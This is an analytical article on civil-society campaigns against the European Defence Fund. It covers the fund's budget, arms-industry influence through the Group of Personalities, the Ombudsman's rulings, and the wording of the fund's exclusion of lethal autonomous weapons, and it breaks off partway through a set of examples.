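# Civil society opposition to the European Defence Fund and EU funding of autonomous weapons

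## The European Defence Fund and the objection to military research in the EU budget

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is a European Union programme that pays companies, research institutes and universities in different countries to develop military technology together. It runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of €9.453 billion, and is the first large use of the EU's common budget for this purpose. Peace groups and arms-trade researchers have campaigned against it since its pilot programmes. Some of their complaints concern who shaped the fund, which weapons it may support and how much the public can find out about it. Their oldest and most basic complaint is that a budget that mostly pays for farming, poorer regions, civilian research and aid should not pay for weapons development at all.

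### What the fund pays for

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets the fund's rules. A third of the money (€3.151 billion) goes to research and the rest (€6.302 billion) to development, which covers design, prototypes, testing and certification, but not production. Between 4% and 8% of the total must go to "disruptive technologies", roughly those that would change how armed forces fight.

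Applicants normally form a consortium of at least three organisations from three different EU or associated countries. The associated countries are Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and, since December 2025, Ukraine. A company with a controlling owner outside these countries can take part only if its host government approves safeguards, such as measures to keep sensitive information from the owner. The legislators also barred funding for weapons that international law prohibits and for some autonomous weapons, and they required every proposal to pass an ethics screening.

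The fund can cover the whole eligible cost of research, studies and design. The base rate is 20% for prototypes and 80% for testing and certification. Development projects can receive up to 35 percentage points more by including smaller firms or by belonging to PESCO, a framework in which member states run joint military projects. A prototype can therefore get at most 55% of its costs from the fund, and the consortium must show who will pay the rest. From the prototype stage on, the consortium must also show that at least two participating countries intend to buy the product or use the technology.

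Before creating the European Defence Fund, the EU ran a €90 million research pilot (PADR, 2017 to 2019) and a €500 million development pilot (EDIDP, 2019 to 2020). These followed the 2016 report of the Group of Personalities, an advisory group that included arms company representatives. In 2018, before the second pilot had started, the Commission proposed a full fund of €13 billion. Parliament voted on a provisional deal in 2019, and governments then cut the sum in the wider budget negotiations. Parliament held its final vote on 29 April 2021, and the regulation bears the same date.

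Published figures for the fund's size differ mostly because some are in 2018 prices and others in current prices, which allow for inflation over the seven years. Paul Taylor (2026), in *EDF 2.0*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, writes that governments cut the Commission's proposal from €11.45 billion to €7.01 billion in 2018 prices. In current prices, the cut was from €13 billion to €7.95 billion, which most campaign texts round to €8 billion. In 2024 the legislators added €1.5 billion for a scheme to support strategic technologies, bringing the total now in the law to €9.453 billion.

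ENAAT's campaign newsletter *News from the Brussels' Bubble* (2025) also gives a figure of €7.3 billion, which matches neither price base. It cites the news site Euractiv but does not explain how the figure was calculated. Transfers to other defence schemes may explain part of the gap. One such scheme, a fast-track innovation programme that the Commission announced in March 2026, would take €35 million from the EDF, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *EU Military Spending until 2027* (2026).

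### Who objects, and to what

The European Network Against the Arms Trade (ENAAT) coordinates much of the opposition in Brussels. Its members include Vredesactie, a Belgian peace organisation that has concentrated on industry lobbying and ethics checks; the Dutch campaign Stop Wapenhandel; and Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona that studies military spending. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group in Amsterdam, works with them on the EU budget. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties and state secrecy in Europe, came to the subject through its work on EU "security research" and the companies funded to do it.

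These groups want the EU to stop funding military technology, or at least to move the money elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and humanitarian effects of weapons, have the narrower aim of limiting particular weapons, whoever pays for them. A tightly drafted ban on funding autonomous weapons would therefore address much of their concern about the fund, but not ENAAT's main objection.

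### From civilian budgets to arms races

The fullest early version of the objection in principle is *The risks of the new EU Defence Fund*, a joint statement from November 2018 on Statewatch's site. ENAAT's page is titled *44 non-profit organisations across Europe alert on 4 major risks*, but Statewatch's copy lists 42 signatories, which do not include Stop Killer Robots or Article 36. The signatories argue that EU money for weapons research is money lost to civilian needs. They also argue that the fund exists to make arms companies competitive, that competitive arms companies export more, and that these exports fuel arms races, which in turn fuel wars.

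The signatories calculated that a €13 billion fund would take €1.85 billion a year from civilian purposes, just as Brexit was costing the budget an estimated €10 billion a year. They also expected it to draw scarce engineers away from civilian work. Their calculation holds in a limited sense, because governments fix spending ceilings for seven years and money allocated to one heading is not available for another. But the fund started at about three fifths of the size they feared, and security and defence still gets a small share of the budget. In 2027 it gets €3.08 billion out of €199.7 billion, or 1.5%, according to Fox and Lion's *EU agrees 2027 budget with €3.1 billion for defence* (2026). The calculation also doesn't show which civilian programme would otherwise have had the money, or whether governments would have paid it in at all.

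The signatories conceded that pooled research could save money by reducing duplication. But they argued that any savings would stay within military spending, because the Commission had presented EU funding as an addition to national military budgets.

Under Article 3 of the European Defence Fund (EDF) regulation, the fund's general objective is to "foster the competitiveness, efficiency and innovation capacity" of Europe's defence industry. Under the same article, a stronger industry contributes to strategic autonomy, the capacity to act without depending on outside powers. Critics who call the EDF an industrial subsidy are describing its stated purpose, although its supporters would say that the industry is a means to defence.

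Under Article 12(c), evaluators credit a project for "creating new market opportunities across the Union and beyond", and "beyond" seems to include arms sales outside the EU. Articles 20(9) and 23(3) leave export policy to the member states. The fund's safeguard covers the technology but not the finished weapon. A company must notify the Commission before it transfers ownership of EDF results to a non-associated country, and must repay the grant if the transfer contravenes EU security interests. As far as the fund's rules are concerned, a firm needs only its own government's licence to sell a missile built on those results to a Gulf monarchy.

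The critics are right that the fund rewards export potential and adds no control of its own over weapons sales. It is unclear whether it will raise exports. Article 12(c) is one of six award criteria, and the two-buyer rule for prototypes favours products with customers in Europe, though the 2018 signatories had already argued that European markets are too small to absorb what the industry makes. There is also little to measure yet because, as Taylor notes, no EDF project had finished when the Commission published its evaluation in June 2025.

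In 2019, more than a thousand researchers (1,035, from 25 countries) signed an appeal against EU military research, warning that it would divert resources and risk fuelling an arms race (The Brussels Times, *Academics oppose European military research programme*). Days earlier, the French outlet Disclose had published a military intelligence note confirming that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were using French weapons in Yemen. The EDF had no role in developing or producing those weapons, but their use shows what national licensing can permit, and the EDF leaves that system in place.

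The weakest part of the objection is the claim that the EDF fuels arms races and conflict. The 2018 signatories accepted that weapons do not in themselves cause conflicts, but argued that a greater supply makes governments and armed groups readier to use force. The EDF's small size also counts against the idea that it drives arms races. It spends about €1 billion a year, while EU member states spent around €408 billion on their militaries in 2025, according to Stop Wapenhandel's conversion of figures from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The fund has a larger share of defence research and development funding in the EU, 15% according to Taylor.

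ENAAT (2021) also objected on legal grounds, telling members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on the day of the 2021 vote that the EU treaties prohibit spending EU money for military purposes. The relevant clause, Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union, bars only "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications" from the budget. On an ordinary reading, developing a weapon is not a military operation, and the legislators based the EDF on treaty provisions for industry and research. ENAAT's argument is stronger as a complaint that the EU has abandoned the idea of itself as a peace project.

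### The case for the fund

Supporters of the fund point first to waste, because European governments develop and buy much of their equipment separately, in small runs, and their armed forces then struggle to operate together. The fund's aims under Article 3 therefore include economies of scale, less duplication and common standards. According to Taylor, the EDF accounts for about half of all collaborative defence research in the EU, with 224 projects and some 700 participating organisations. Small and medium-sized firms make up 43% of the recipients and get roughly 20% of the money.

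Then there is Russia. The EDF began a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Taylor argues that the war has made it more necessary. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has spoken of an "urgent need to rebuild, replenish and modernise" member states' armed forces. A factsheet from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, adds pressure from Washington for Europeans to take more responsibility for their own defence. (The same factsheet advertises up to $700 billion of member-state spending as fully open to American arms companies, which sits oddly with strategic autonomy. The EDF's own ownership rules are much stricter.)

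Stop Wapenhandel's *Military and related spending in the MFF 2028–34 proposal* (2026) answers that EU states together already far outspend Russia, which has failed to defeat Ukraine in more than four years. This is a serious argument against raising total spending, but a weaker one against the EDF, which is meant to reduce fragmentation. If Europe spends more than Russia and still feels unprotected, fragmentation is one of the likelier reasons.

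Taylor wants a larger fund after 2027, partly because he fears that governments rushing to buy ammunition and drones will neglect research into the next generation of equipment. He acknowledges that critics of the fund's management say it lacks strategic direction, that annual budgeting prevents binding commitments beyond a year, that member states have not contributed enough of their own money, and that security classification hides any results. No project had finished by mid-2025, so the case for expansion has to rest on need and on the number of partnerships formed.

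### Civilian research with military customers

The diversion argument depends on a distinction between civilian and military funding. EU research programmes outside the EDF have long had to keep "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Statewatch (2024), working with the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, examined how that rule had affected Israeli drone makers, which can apply for funding because Israel is associated with the EU's civilian research programme.

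The clearest case is also the smallest. In 2020 the start-up Xtend received €50,000 for a feasibility study on its Skylord Xtender drone. By May 2021 it had a contract to supply that type of drone to the US Department of Defense, and in December 2023 The Economist reported that Xtend's drones were in use in Gaza. The company's chief executive spoke of supporting the Israeli military "100%". Statewatch itself doubts that €50,000 made a significant difference, and asks what other purpose a grant to such a company could have had. (Its press summary, *EU-funded drone technology being used in war on Gaza*, credits the grant to Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, but that programme began only in 2021.)

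The larger grants show a looser connection:

| Project | EU funding | Israeli recipients | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponDrone (from 2019) | almost €8 million | Israel Aerospace Industries, €1.4 million; Ministry of Defence, €100,000 | drone fleets for rescue services and forest fires |
| AUTOFLY (2022 to 2023) | almost €2.5 million | Sightec, the whole sum | delivery drones that fly without GPS |
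| UnderSec (from 2023) | almost €6 million | Rafael, almost €450,000; Ministry of Defence, €100,000 | sensors and underwater robots for port security |

AUTOFLY is the most awkward of the three for the Commission. The project set out to overcome deliberate jamming, which is mainly a military problem, and press reports had placed Sightec's systems in Gaza in 2021, before the grant. Still, Statewatch did not trace a weapon back to any of the three projects. Its evidence establishes that civilian research money reached arms companies and a defence ministry, but not that the rule was breached, because the rule restricts only a project's purpose, not who receives the money or what they sell afterwards. None of the money came from the EDF, since Israel is not an associated country of the fund.

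The EU has since relaxed the rule openly. Parliament's industry and research committee approved the compromise text by 49 votes to 7 in November 2025, according to ENAAT, and the legislators adopted it on 19 December as Regulation 2025/2653. The regulation opens Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe programme and the EU's transport infrastructure fund to dual-use projects, which have both civilian and military uses. In Horizon Europe, these projects are eligible through the Accelerator, which finances young technology companies.

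The regulation also added Article 8a to the EDF law, which allows a member state to ask the Commission to move regional development money from its own allocation into the EDF. This money can cover up to 100% of the cost of a prototype, compared with the ordinary base rate of 20%. In 2018, critics had inferred the diversion of funds from budget ceilings, but the law now provides a procedure for it. Regional funds also support defence-related projects outside the EDF. Stop Wapenhandel notes that in March 2026 the commissioner for regional policy said about €11.9 billion of cohesion money, the EU's support for poorer regions, had gone to dual-use investments in drones, space assets and military transport. That is more than the EDF's seven-year budget.

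### The budget for 2028 to 2034

For the next seven years the Commission has proposed to fold the EDF into a European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), which would merge 14 existing instruments and invest in clean industry, health and biotechnology, digital technology, and defence and space. Stop Wapenhandel sets out the sums. The ECF would have €234.3 billion, of which €125.2 billion would go to defence, security and space, and this money could pay for arms factories, stockpiles and joint weapons purchases as well as development. A further €6.44 billion for defence research would carry the Horizon Europe name but follow the ECF's rules. (Taylor's figure of €410 billion for the ECF includes the whole of Horizon Europe, at €175 billion.)

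The Commission describes the package as €131 billion, five times the current level. Campaigners have repeated both figures, sometimes carelessly. In its other factsheet, Stop Wapenhandel claims a rise of "more than 400%", but the chart below the claim shows an increase from €28.97 billion to €131 billion, which is about 350%. The total also includes the EU's space programme, much of which serves civilian users. The upward trend is still clear, as are the cuts proposed alongside it. Farm support would fall from €386.6 billion to €300 billion, and the European Social Fund from €142.7 billion to €121 billion.

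Two open letters took up these figures. In November 2025 the Stop ReArm Europe coalition of more than 800 organisations asked MEPs to vote down the 2026 budget, reject the ECF's defence money and keep Horizon Europe civilian (*Civil society to MEPs*, 2025). The coalition admitted that the restructured budget makes specific transfers from civilian programmes very hard to identify. On 17 June 2026 TNI, ENAAT and Stop ReArm Europe sent heads of government a second letter, ENAAT's *Security for Whom?* (2026). Its signatories are more varied, with anti-poverty, refugee and women's organisations as well as peace groups, and its case is more concrete, noting that €131 billion is nearly 30 times the EU's current health programme. Its demands include a binding rule to exclude companies involved in war crimes or serious human rights abuses from EU funding. The organisers sent a version to MEPs on 1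 July, TNI's *Security for Whom?* (2026).

Neither letter has visibly changed the negotiations. In April 2026 Parliament accepted the defence increase and asked for a budget about 10% larger overall. The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* reports that the member states, in a partial negotiating position on the ECF, left the amount open but asked for defence rules closer to the EDF's, with more national control over awards. In June the Council presidency cut defence, security and resilience from €130 billion to €125 billion and Horizon Europe from €175 billion to €167 billion, Agence Europe reported, so research took the slightly larger proportional cut. The presidency's draft, the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), also excludes defence from the calculation of the 35% of spending reserved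 for climate and environmental goals.

On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, proposed a compromise budget €204 billion (10%) smaller than the Commission's plan. Defence spending would still rise by 232% from the current budget, compared with 57% for Horizon Europe and 23% for external action, which pays for aid and peacebuilding abroad, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). External action would get 21% less than under the Commission's plan, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). On these figures, civilian research and aid would grow, but much more slowly than defence, a milder diversion than the campaigners' language suggests.

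The leaders met that week and ended their talks in the early hours of 27 November without a deal. By the next day, there was serious doubt that they would reach one before the end of the year, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). Until they reach a deal, the ECF has no agreed budget, and the EDF's funding period ends on 31 December 2027.

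## How arms companies helped to design the fund

Campaigners also object to how the fund was created. In 2015 the Commission asked a panel that included six arms company chief executives how the EU should support military research, and most of their companies later received money from the programmes that followed. Campaigners and officials agree on these facts but disagree about how far the panel shaped the fund. It is also unclear whether its members gained anything they would not have got anyway.

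### The Group of Personalities

Elżbieta Bieńkowska, then the commissioner for industry, convened the Group of Personalities in March 2015 and chaired it. The group's *European Defence Research* (2016) lists 16 members. Six were the chief executives of Airbus, BAE Systems, Indra, MBDA, Saab and Finmeccanica (now Leonardo). Two ran research institutes that do military work, Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands. Another member, Arndt Schoenemann, managed an aerospace firm and chaired a group within ASD, the industry's European trade association.

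Nine of the group's sixteen members came from industry. The other seven were the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini; Michael Gahler, a member of the European Parliament; two national parliamentarians; a former Swedish prime minister; and two foreign policy researchers, one of whom had run the European Defence Agency (EDA), through which governments cooperate on military equipment. No member came from a peace or arms control group. Some campaigners count ten industry members because Gahler belonged to an arms lobbying organisation.

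The members met only three times. Their aides, known as "sherpas", did much of the work, drafting the text with Commission officials and the EU's Institute for Security Studies. Fraunhofer's sherpa was Klaus Thoma, who had chaired its defence and security group. *Fanning the flames* (Akkerman, Brunet and colleagues, 2022) reports that during the same period the European Parliament hired Thoma as an independent expert to study whether the EU needed a defence research programme. MEPs who favoured the PADR research pilot then used the study to win over their colleagues. This is the most specific of the conflicts of interest that campaigners allege around the Group.

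### From ASD's request to the Commission's plan

Akkerman and colleagues date the idea to 2010, when ASD called for significant EU funding for defence research. In December 2013, more than a year before the Group first met, the EU's heads of government decided on a "preparatory action", a small trial programme that became PADR. The Group's task was to advise on the programme's design and on what should follow it.

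In June 2015 it asked for a trial budget "preferably up to the maximum budget allowed by the legal framework", in a statement that appears in the European Defence Agency's *High-level Group of Personalities on defence research issues statement* (2015). Its final report, in February 2016, was much more detailed, and the Commission followed a good deal of it:

| What the Group recommended | What happened |
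|---|---|
| €75–100 million for the trial programme | €90 million for 2017 to 2019 |
| At least €3.5 billion for research from 2021 to 2027 | The Commission proposed the same sum; the EDF began with about €2.7 billion for research |
| Full coverage of direct research costs | PADR paid 100% |
| Ownership of results by the companies and institutes in each project | Adopted |
| An advisory board with access to the highest level of the EU institutions | The Commission proposed a coordination board that would include industry "as appropriate" |

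The €3.5 billion the Group had asked for was for research alone. The Commission's plan added a second strand for developing equipment, which now takes two thirds of the EDF, so the industry as a whole ended up with far more. Campaigners overstate the importance of the ownership rule. Akkerman and colleagues contrast it with a norm of joint ownership with the EU, but under Horizon 2020, the civilian research programme of the time, participants also owned the results they produced.

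The industry did not win every argument. ASD was unenthusiastic about special provisions for small firms, arguing that large companies had skills and facilities that most small ones could not sustain. But governments of countries without a big arms company secured the provisions.

Campaigners also accuse the Commission of copying the Group's text, but their accounts differ on how much it copied. *Fanning the Flames* (2022), a Transnational Institute study by Akkerman and colleagues, says the Commission took over "terminology" verbatim, while the study's web summary says it took over "entire sections". The clearest match is a sentence about money. In both texts, it begins "Given the importance of defence research investment" and then cites, in the same words, the size of national research budgets and the expense of advanced military technology. The Group concludes that the programme "will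 need" at least €3.5 billion over seven years. The European Commission's *European Defence Action Plan* (2016) says it "may need" €500 million a year, which also comes to €3.5 billion over seven years.

The Commission credited the Group in that sentence, along with a European Parliament report that had asked for the same sum. A matching sentence is evidence that the Commission took "terminology" from the Group, but not "entire sections", and officials who ask for advice often reuse its wording. *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a report for Centre Delàs, claims that sentences from the arms lobby also passed through the Group's report into calls for proposals, applications and project descriptions. The figure matters more than the phrasing, because eight of the people who proposed this budget for the research programme ran organisations that could expect to receive some of the money.

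### Meetings and lobbying budgets

The fullest study of the lobbying is *Securing Profits* by Bram Vranken, which Vredesactie published in October 2017. Vranken used freedom of information requests to obtain internal documents, including the Commission's own list of its meetings with arms companies. According to Vredesactie's summary of the study, *How the arms lobby is hijacking Europe’s defence policy*, at least 36 meetings between 2013 and 2016 dealt with PADR alone. The EDA had so much correspondence with industry that officials called screening it item by item an "excessive administrative burden". The ten largest arms companies had doubled their combined annual EU lobbying budget in five years, from €2.8 million to €5.6 million.

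Other accounts of the study give different numbers of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, counts 37, all with the Commission's industry department. *How the arms industry is hijacking EU policy*, from the British Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), gives at least 46 since 2014. Citing Belgian national bank data, CAAT also states that ASD under-declared its lobbying budget tenfold. Corporate Europe Observatory says only that the data show a large budget for the organisation as a whole, which leads campaigners to suspect under-reporting. A trade association also spends money on things other than lobbying, so the total budget doesn't prove that ASD under-reported.

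The budget figures come from companies' own declarations to the EU's Transparency Register. A rise can mean more lobbying or fuller declarations. The figures also do not separate defence from other business, which is a particular problem for Airbus because it earns most of its money outside defence. Meetings are better evidence, but they show access rather than influence, since a department planning a research programme will talk to the companies likely to carry it out.

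The arms companies' role is more telling if nobody else was heard, and Vranken concluded that neither civil society nor Parliament had any substantial input. This looks right about civil society but goes too far about Parliament, since an MEP sat in the Group and Parliament had initiated a smaller pilot project on defence research and voted for the PADR money in October 2016.

### An earlier Group of Personalities

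The Commission had used this method before. Statewatch's *Market Forces*, a 2017 study with TNI, traces EU "security research" (border surveillance, biometrics, police technology) back to another Group of Personalities, set up in 2003. That group's proposals became the European Security Research Programme, which joined the EU budget in 2007 and had spent €1.4 billion by 2013. Private companies received about 40% of the money. Thales received the most of any company, €28.5 million, and BAE Systems and Indra were also among the main corporate recipients. Fraunhofer, a research organisation, received €51.5 million, more than any company. By 2017 a former chairman of ASD was chairing the programme's official advisory group.

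Statewatch describes the 2015 defence group as a sequel, and it resembles its predecessor closely enough to suggest a repeated practice. But the pressure did not come only from companies. In 2011, national officials and MEPs blocked the Commission's attempt to broaden security research beyond technology. Some of the MEPs had close connections to the industry, but governments had their own reasons for wanting the hardware.

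### Who got the money

Akkerman and colleagues could break down the funding for 29 of the 62 projects in the two pilot programmes. These 29 were worth €280.92 million, of which organisations with a seat in the Group had received over €86 million, or 30.7%. About 40% of the PADR budget went to its largest project, a naval surveillance scheme called OCEAN2020, run by a consortium led by Leonardo. The 30.7% is an early figure. By December 2022 the Commission had published the breakdown for 73.6% of the pilots' budget, according to ENAAT's *New publication now in 8 languages* (2022).

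The EDF itself has followed a similar pattern. Leonardo, Thales, Airbus, Saab and Indra received over 30% of the €1.166 billion in its 2021 call. Brunet concludes that the companies that had influenced the Group "clearly profit" from the result. The latest data, from ENAAT's *Who profits from EU subsidies for the arms industry?* (2026), cover the fund's first three years. About a thousand organisations received grants, but almost a quarter of the money went to Leonardo, Thales and Airbus, counting their subsidiaries and joint ventures. Almost two thirds of the money went to France, Italy, Germany and Spain.

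One objection is that these companies dominate European arms production and would win a large share of any such fund, whoever had advised on it. The best evidence for this is Thales, which had no seat in the Group but took part in more EDF projects than any other organisation from 2021 to 2025, according to Fiott (2026), a policy brief from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Thales appears 105 times, ahead of Leonardo (75), Indra (68), Fraunhofer (60), Saab (53) and TNO (50). The other five all had seats, so the ranking gives some support to both sides.

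Akkerman and colleagues' profiles of the largest recipients allow a rough test:

| Company | Seat in the Group | Arms revenue, 2020 | Pilot funding traced | Meetings with the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | yes | $11.2 billion | €28.7 million | 47 |
| Indra | yes | $0.6 billion | €22.8 million | 17 |
| Safran | no | $4.7 billion | €22.3 million | 15 |
| Thales | no | $9.2 billion | €18.6 million | 28 |
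| Airbus | yes | $12.0 billion | €10.2 million | 222 |
| Saab | yes | $3.4 billion | €10.1 million | 16 |
| Hensoldt | no (sold by Airbus in 2017) | $1.4 billion | €8.1 million | 3 |

For every billion dollars of arms revenue, the four companies with a seat received about €2.6 million and the three without received about €3.2 million. On these numbers, a seat brought no advantage. Funding did not rise with lobbying either, although Akkerman and colleagues assert a "direct causal relationship" between the two. Airbus had by far the most meetings but received less than half as much as Safran.

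This comparison is fragile. It covers less than half of the pilots' money and only seven companies, all chosen because they received a lot. It leaves out the largest project, a €98.1 million drone led by Airbus with Leonardo in the consortium. If Airbus and Leonardo got even a sixth of that sum, the gap would close. Indra had a twentieth of Airbus's arms revenue but more than twice its traced funding, which doesn't fit the rival explanation either.

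A comparison between companies also does not test the stronger complaint, that the whole industry gained from a programme designed on its terms. ASD's seat represented firms that had no seat of their own. Some of the big companies' dominance may also come from how the Commission ran the pilots. A study for the European Parliament, which Akkerman and colleagues cite, found that short deadlines had made it "quasi-impossible for new entrants" to join a consortium unless they had already worked with a company in it. There is decent evidence that established companies benefited as a group, but very little that individual members were rewarded for their advice.

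### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's answer

In May 2016 ENAAT asked the Commission why the Group was missing from its public register of expert groups. Registration would have subjected the Group to rules on publishing agendas and minutes and on choosing a balanced membership. The Commission replied six months later that the Group had finished its work and no longer existed. ENAAT complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

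The European Commission defended itself in *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*. It apologised for the delay but argued that expert groups give technical advice, whereas the Group included five political figures and gave "strategic and political" advice. It added that the Group's report had been one source among others for the Defence Action Plan, that the Group had disbanded months before the plan appeared, and that two registered expert groups would deal with the technical details. The Commission did not explain why industry held so many of the seats, but it acknowledged, as Bieńkowska had in her foreword to the Group's report, that the Group had been important in shaping the plans for the pilot.

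In *Decision in case 811/2017/EA* (2018), the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found no maladministration and accepted that a body with serving politicians in it was hard to class as an expert group. But she considered the €3.5 billion recommendation arguably too specific to count as general strategic advice. She wrote that it "defies common sense" for the Commission to be able to avoid its transparency standards simply by appointing a politician to an advisory body. In her view, the rules on balance and open selection should have applied to the non-political members, especially as their companies could be eligible for the money and later received some of it.

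The Commission agreed to publish the Group's agendas, minutes and submissions, except where disclosure would harm interests such as defence or commercial confidentiality. It also accepted similar rules for any future Group of Personalities, according to its *Comments of the Commission on the decision of the European Ombudsman*. By then the pilots were running and the Commission had proposed the full fund.

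### The agency chief who joined Airbus

O'Reilly's second inquiry concerned Jorge Domecq, who ran the EDA from February 2015 to January 2020. He had represented Mogherini in the Group, and his agency later managed PADR. In 2020 he took two jobs at Airbus, as head of public affairs for Airbus Spain and as a strategic adviser to Airbus Defence and Space.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Defence Agency handled the applications*, Domecq asked the EDA for permission on 28 July, signed a contract on 17 August and began work on 1 September. The agency approved both jobs six days later, with conditions, and then issued him a warning for starting early. Domecq said the adviser's job would not include lobbying the EU. But he would be advising Dirk Hoke, an Airbus executive who had lobbied him at the agency, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Airbus’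 direct and indirect lobbying* (2021).

O'Reilly found maladministration, concluding that the EDA should have forbidden the adviser's job and that the conditions it set were too weak for the risks involved. The agency admitted that it had neither the resources nor the competence to monitor them systematically. It had also never asked Domecq when he first heard about the jobs, so nobody established whether he had been in talks with Airbus while still in office. The EDA told her that he had played no part in awarding the contracts it gave an Airbus company in 2019, and she did not find that he had favoured Airbus.

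The case is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards at the agency than of who designed the fund. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Defence Agency (EDA) handled the application* (2022), the EDA questioned her findings but agreed in essence to forbid such moves in future where there is a clear conflict of interest, and to give senior staff the criteria in advance.

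## The rule against funding weapons without human control

Arms companies helped shape the budget of the European Defence Fund (EDF), but the fund's limit on autonomous weapons came from the European Parliament. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The EDF law bars funding for some of these weapons but not others. Campaigners disagree about how useful the limit is, and the member states now want different wording in the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), which would absorb the EDF from 2028.

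### From a recital to a binding exclusion

The Commission's 2018 proposal mentioned weapons designed to kill "without any human control over the engagement decisions" only as an example in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not binding. The recital made their eligibility for funding "subject to developments in international law". No treaty banned these weapons, so the Commission could have funded them until one did.

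ENAAT objected on the day of the proposal. In *The European Defence Fund will merely benefit the industry*, it predicted an arms race in autonomous weapons and warned that companies would use the money to develop "controversial weaponry" for use or export. Parltrack's *150 Amendments of Constanze KREHL related to 2018/0254(COD)* shows that Krehl, a German MEP, tried to add to the recital that these weapons "should be excluded from Union funding". In September 2018, Parliament voted by an overwhelming majority to call for an international ban, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against “killer robots”*.

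That November, 177 scientists from 17 countries published Vredesactie's open letter *From unmanned to autonomous weapons* the day before the European Defence Agency's annual conference on autonomous systems. They argued that weapons which choose their own targets could not comply with the law of armed conflict and would threaten human dignity. As evidence that the EU was moving towards such weapons, they cited two projects, the naval surveillance scheme OCEAN2020 and a rumoured armed ground vehicle from Estonia, Latvia and Finland that could identify and track targets up to 5 km away.

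Neither was an autonomous weapon as the letter described it, because tracking a target is different from deciding to attack it. But the scientists had a point that the line between unmanned and autonomous systems is thin. A vehicle that already finds and follows a target may need little more than new software to fire on it. The signatories included the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Pere Brunet, a computer scientist who later wrote about the fund for Centre Delàs, along with many people from unrelated fields. In December, Sciences Citoyennes' *State of play EU Defence Fund*, an open letter to MEPs before their first vote on the fund, repeated the warning about "killer robots".

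Parliament went further than Krehl's recital and put a funding exclusion in the binding articles. Anna Turek's *The European Defence Fund: autonomous weapons and the EU budget* (2024), a discussion paper for Article 36, traces how the wording changed. Parliament's first version excluded any weapon without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text requires only that such control be possible, applies only to strikes against humans, and exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

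### What the words cover

Article 10(6) of the regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2021 bars funding for anything that international law already prohibits. It also bars funding for "actions for the development of lethal autonomous weapons" that work "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions", but only "when carrying out strikes against humans", and almost every phrase of this wording is open to interpretation.

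The ban on "development" probably covers research as well. A company could argue otherwise because the law divides projects into research actions and development actions, but the article applies to both. The ban on funding illegal weapons also uses the same words, so the company's reading would let the fund pay for research into chemical weapons.

"Lethal" presumably refers to the effect a weapon's designers intend. The rule would then not cover a system meant to stun people, even if it selected its targets by itself.

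"Meaningful human control" is the most important phrase in the rule and the vaguest. The campaign group Article 36 has promoted it since 2013 to mean more than having a person somewhere in the process. Broadly, someone must understand what the weapon will attack and in what circumstances, and be able to prevent an attack they did not intend. The regulation does not define how much understanding or control it requires.

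Parliament has used the idea of human control in two ways. Its 2021 resolution on military AI requires that a human always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action, according to Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. The MEP behind the resolution also said that operators "must be able to correct or disable" a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first standard is much stricter, because a person who can disable a system need not have chosen its target. The Commission's guidance does not settle which standard applies. For systems that support human decisions, as Turek notes, the Commission asks applicants how people will keep meaningful control over "the most important aspects" of the process, which leaves open what those aspects are.

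The word "possibility" weakens the rule further. Read literally, it makes a weapon eligible if people *can* control it, whether or not soldiers do so in battle. There is a sensible reason for this wording, since the fund pays for designs and prototypes and the Commission has no say in how an army later uses the product. But it means a manufacturer might comply by adding a manual mode. The law firm CMS writes in 2026 guidance that projects involving autonomous weapons "must ensure meaningful human control", which is stricter than the regulation.

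"Strikes against humans" could mean strikes aimed at people, or any strikes that will foreseeably kill people. The drafting history supports the narrower meaning, since Parliament's version covered all "individual targets" and the negotiators dropped that wording.

The exception is odd because the rule would not have stopped early warning systems, which do not attack anyone, or systems that shoot down missiles, which do not strike humans. Perhaps the negotiators only wanted to reassure makers of air defences. Otherwise the exception must permit something that the rule would exclude, such as an automatic gun that defends a military base against intruders. Turek leaves this question for a separate analysis.

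### Four examples

The following examples are illustrations, not Commission rulings.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. One might have an automatic mode in which it picks out a soldier by itself and an operator watching a video feed has a few seconds to press an abort button. This weapon would probably be eligible for EU funding, because the operator can turn off the automatic mode and can stop the attack.

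There is a decent argument against funding a weapon that gives its operator only an abort button and a few seconds to use it. The rule refers to control over selection as well as engagement, and an abort button lets the operator veto the attack but not choose the target. A few seconds may also be too short to tell a soldier from a farmer, and jamming could cut the operator's link to the weapon. Without misreading the law, one evaluator could reject the project because this control is not "meaningful", and another could approve it because the rule asks only for the "possibility" of such control.

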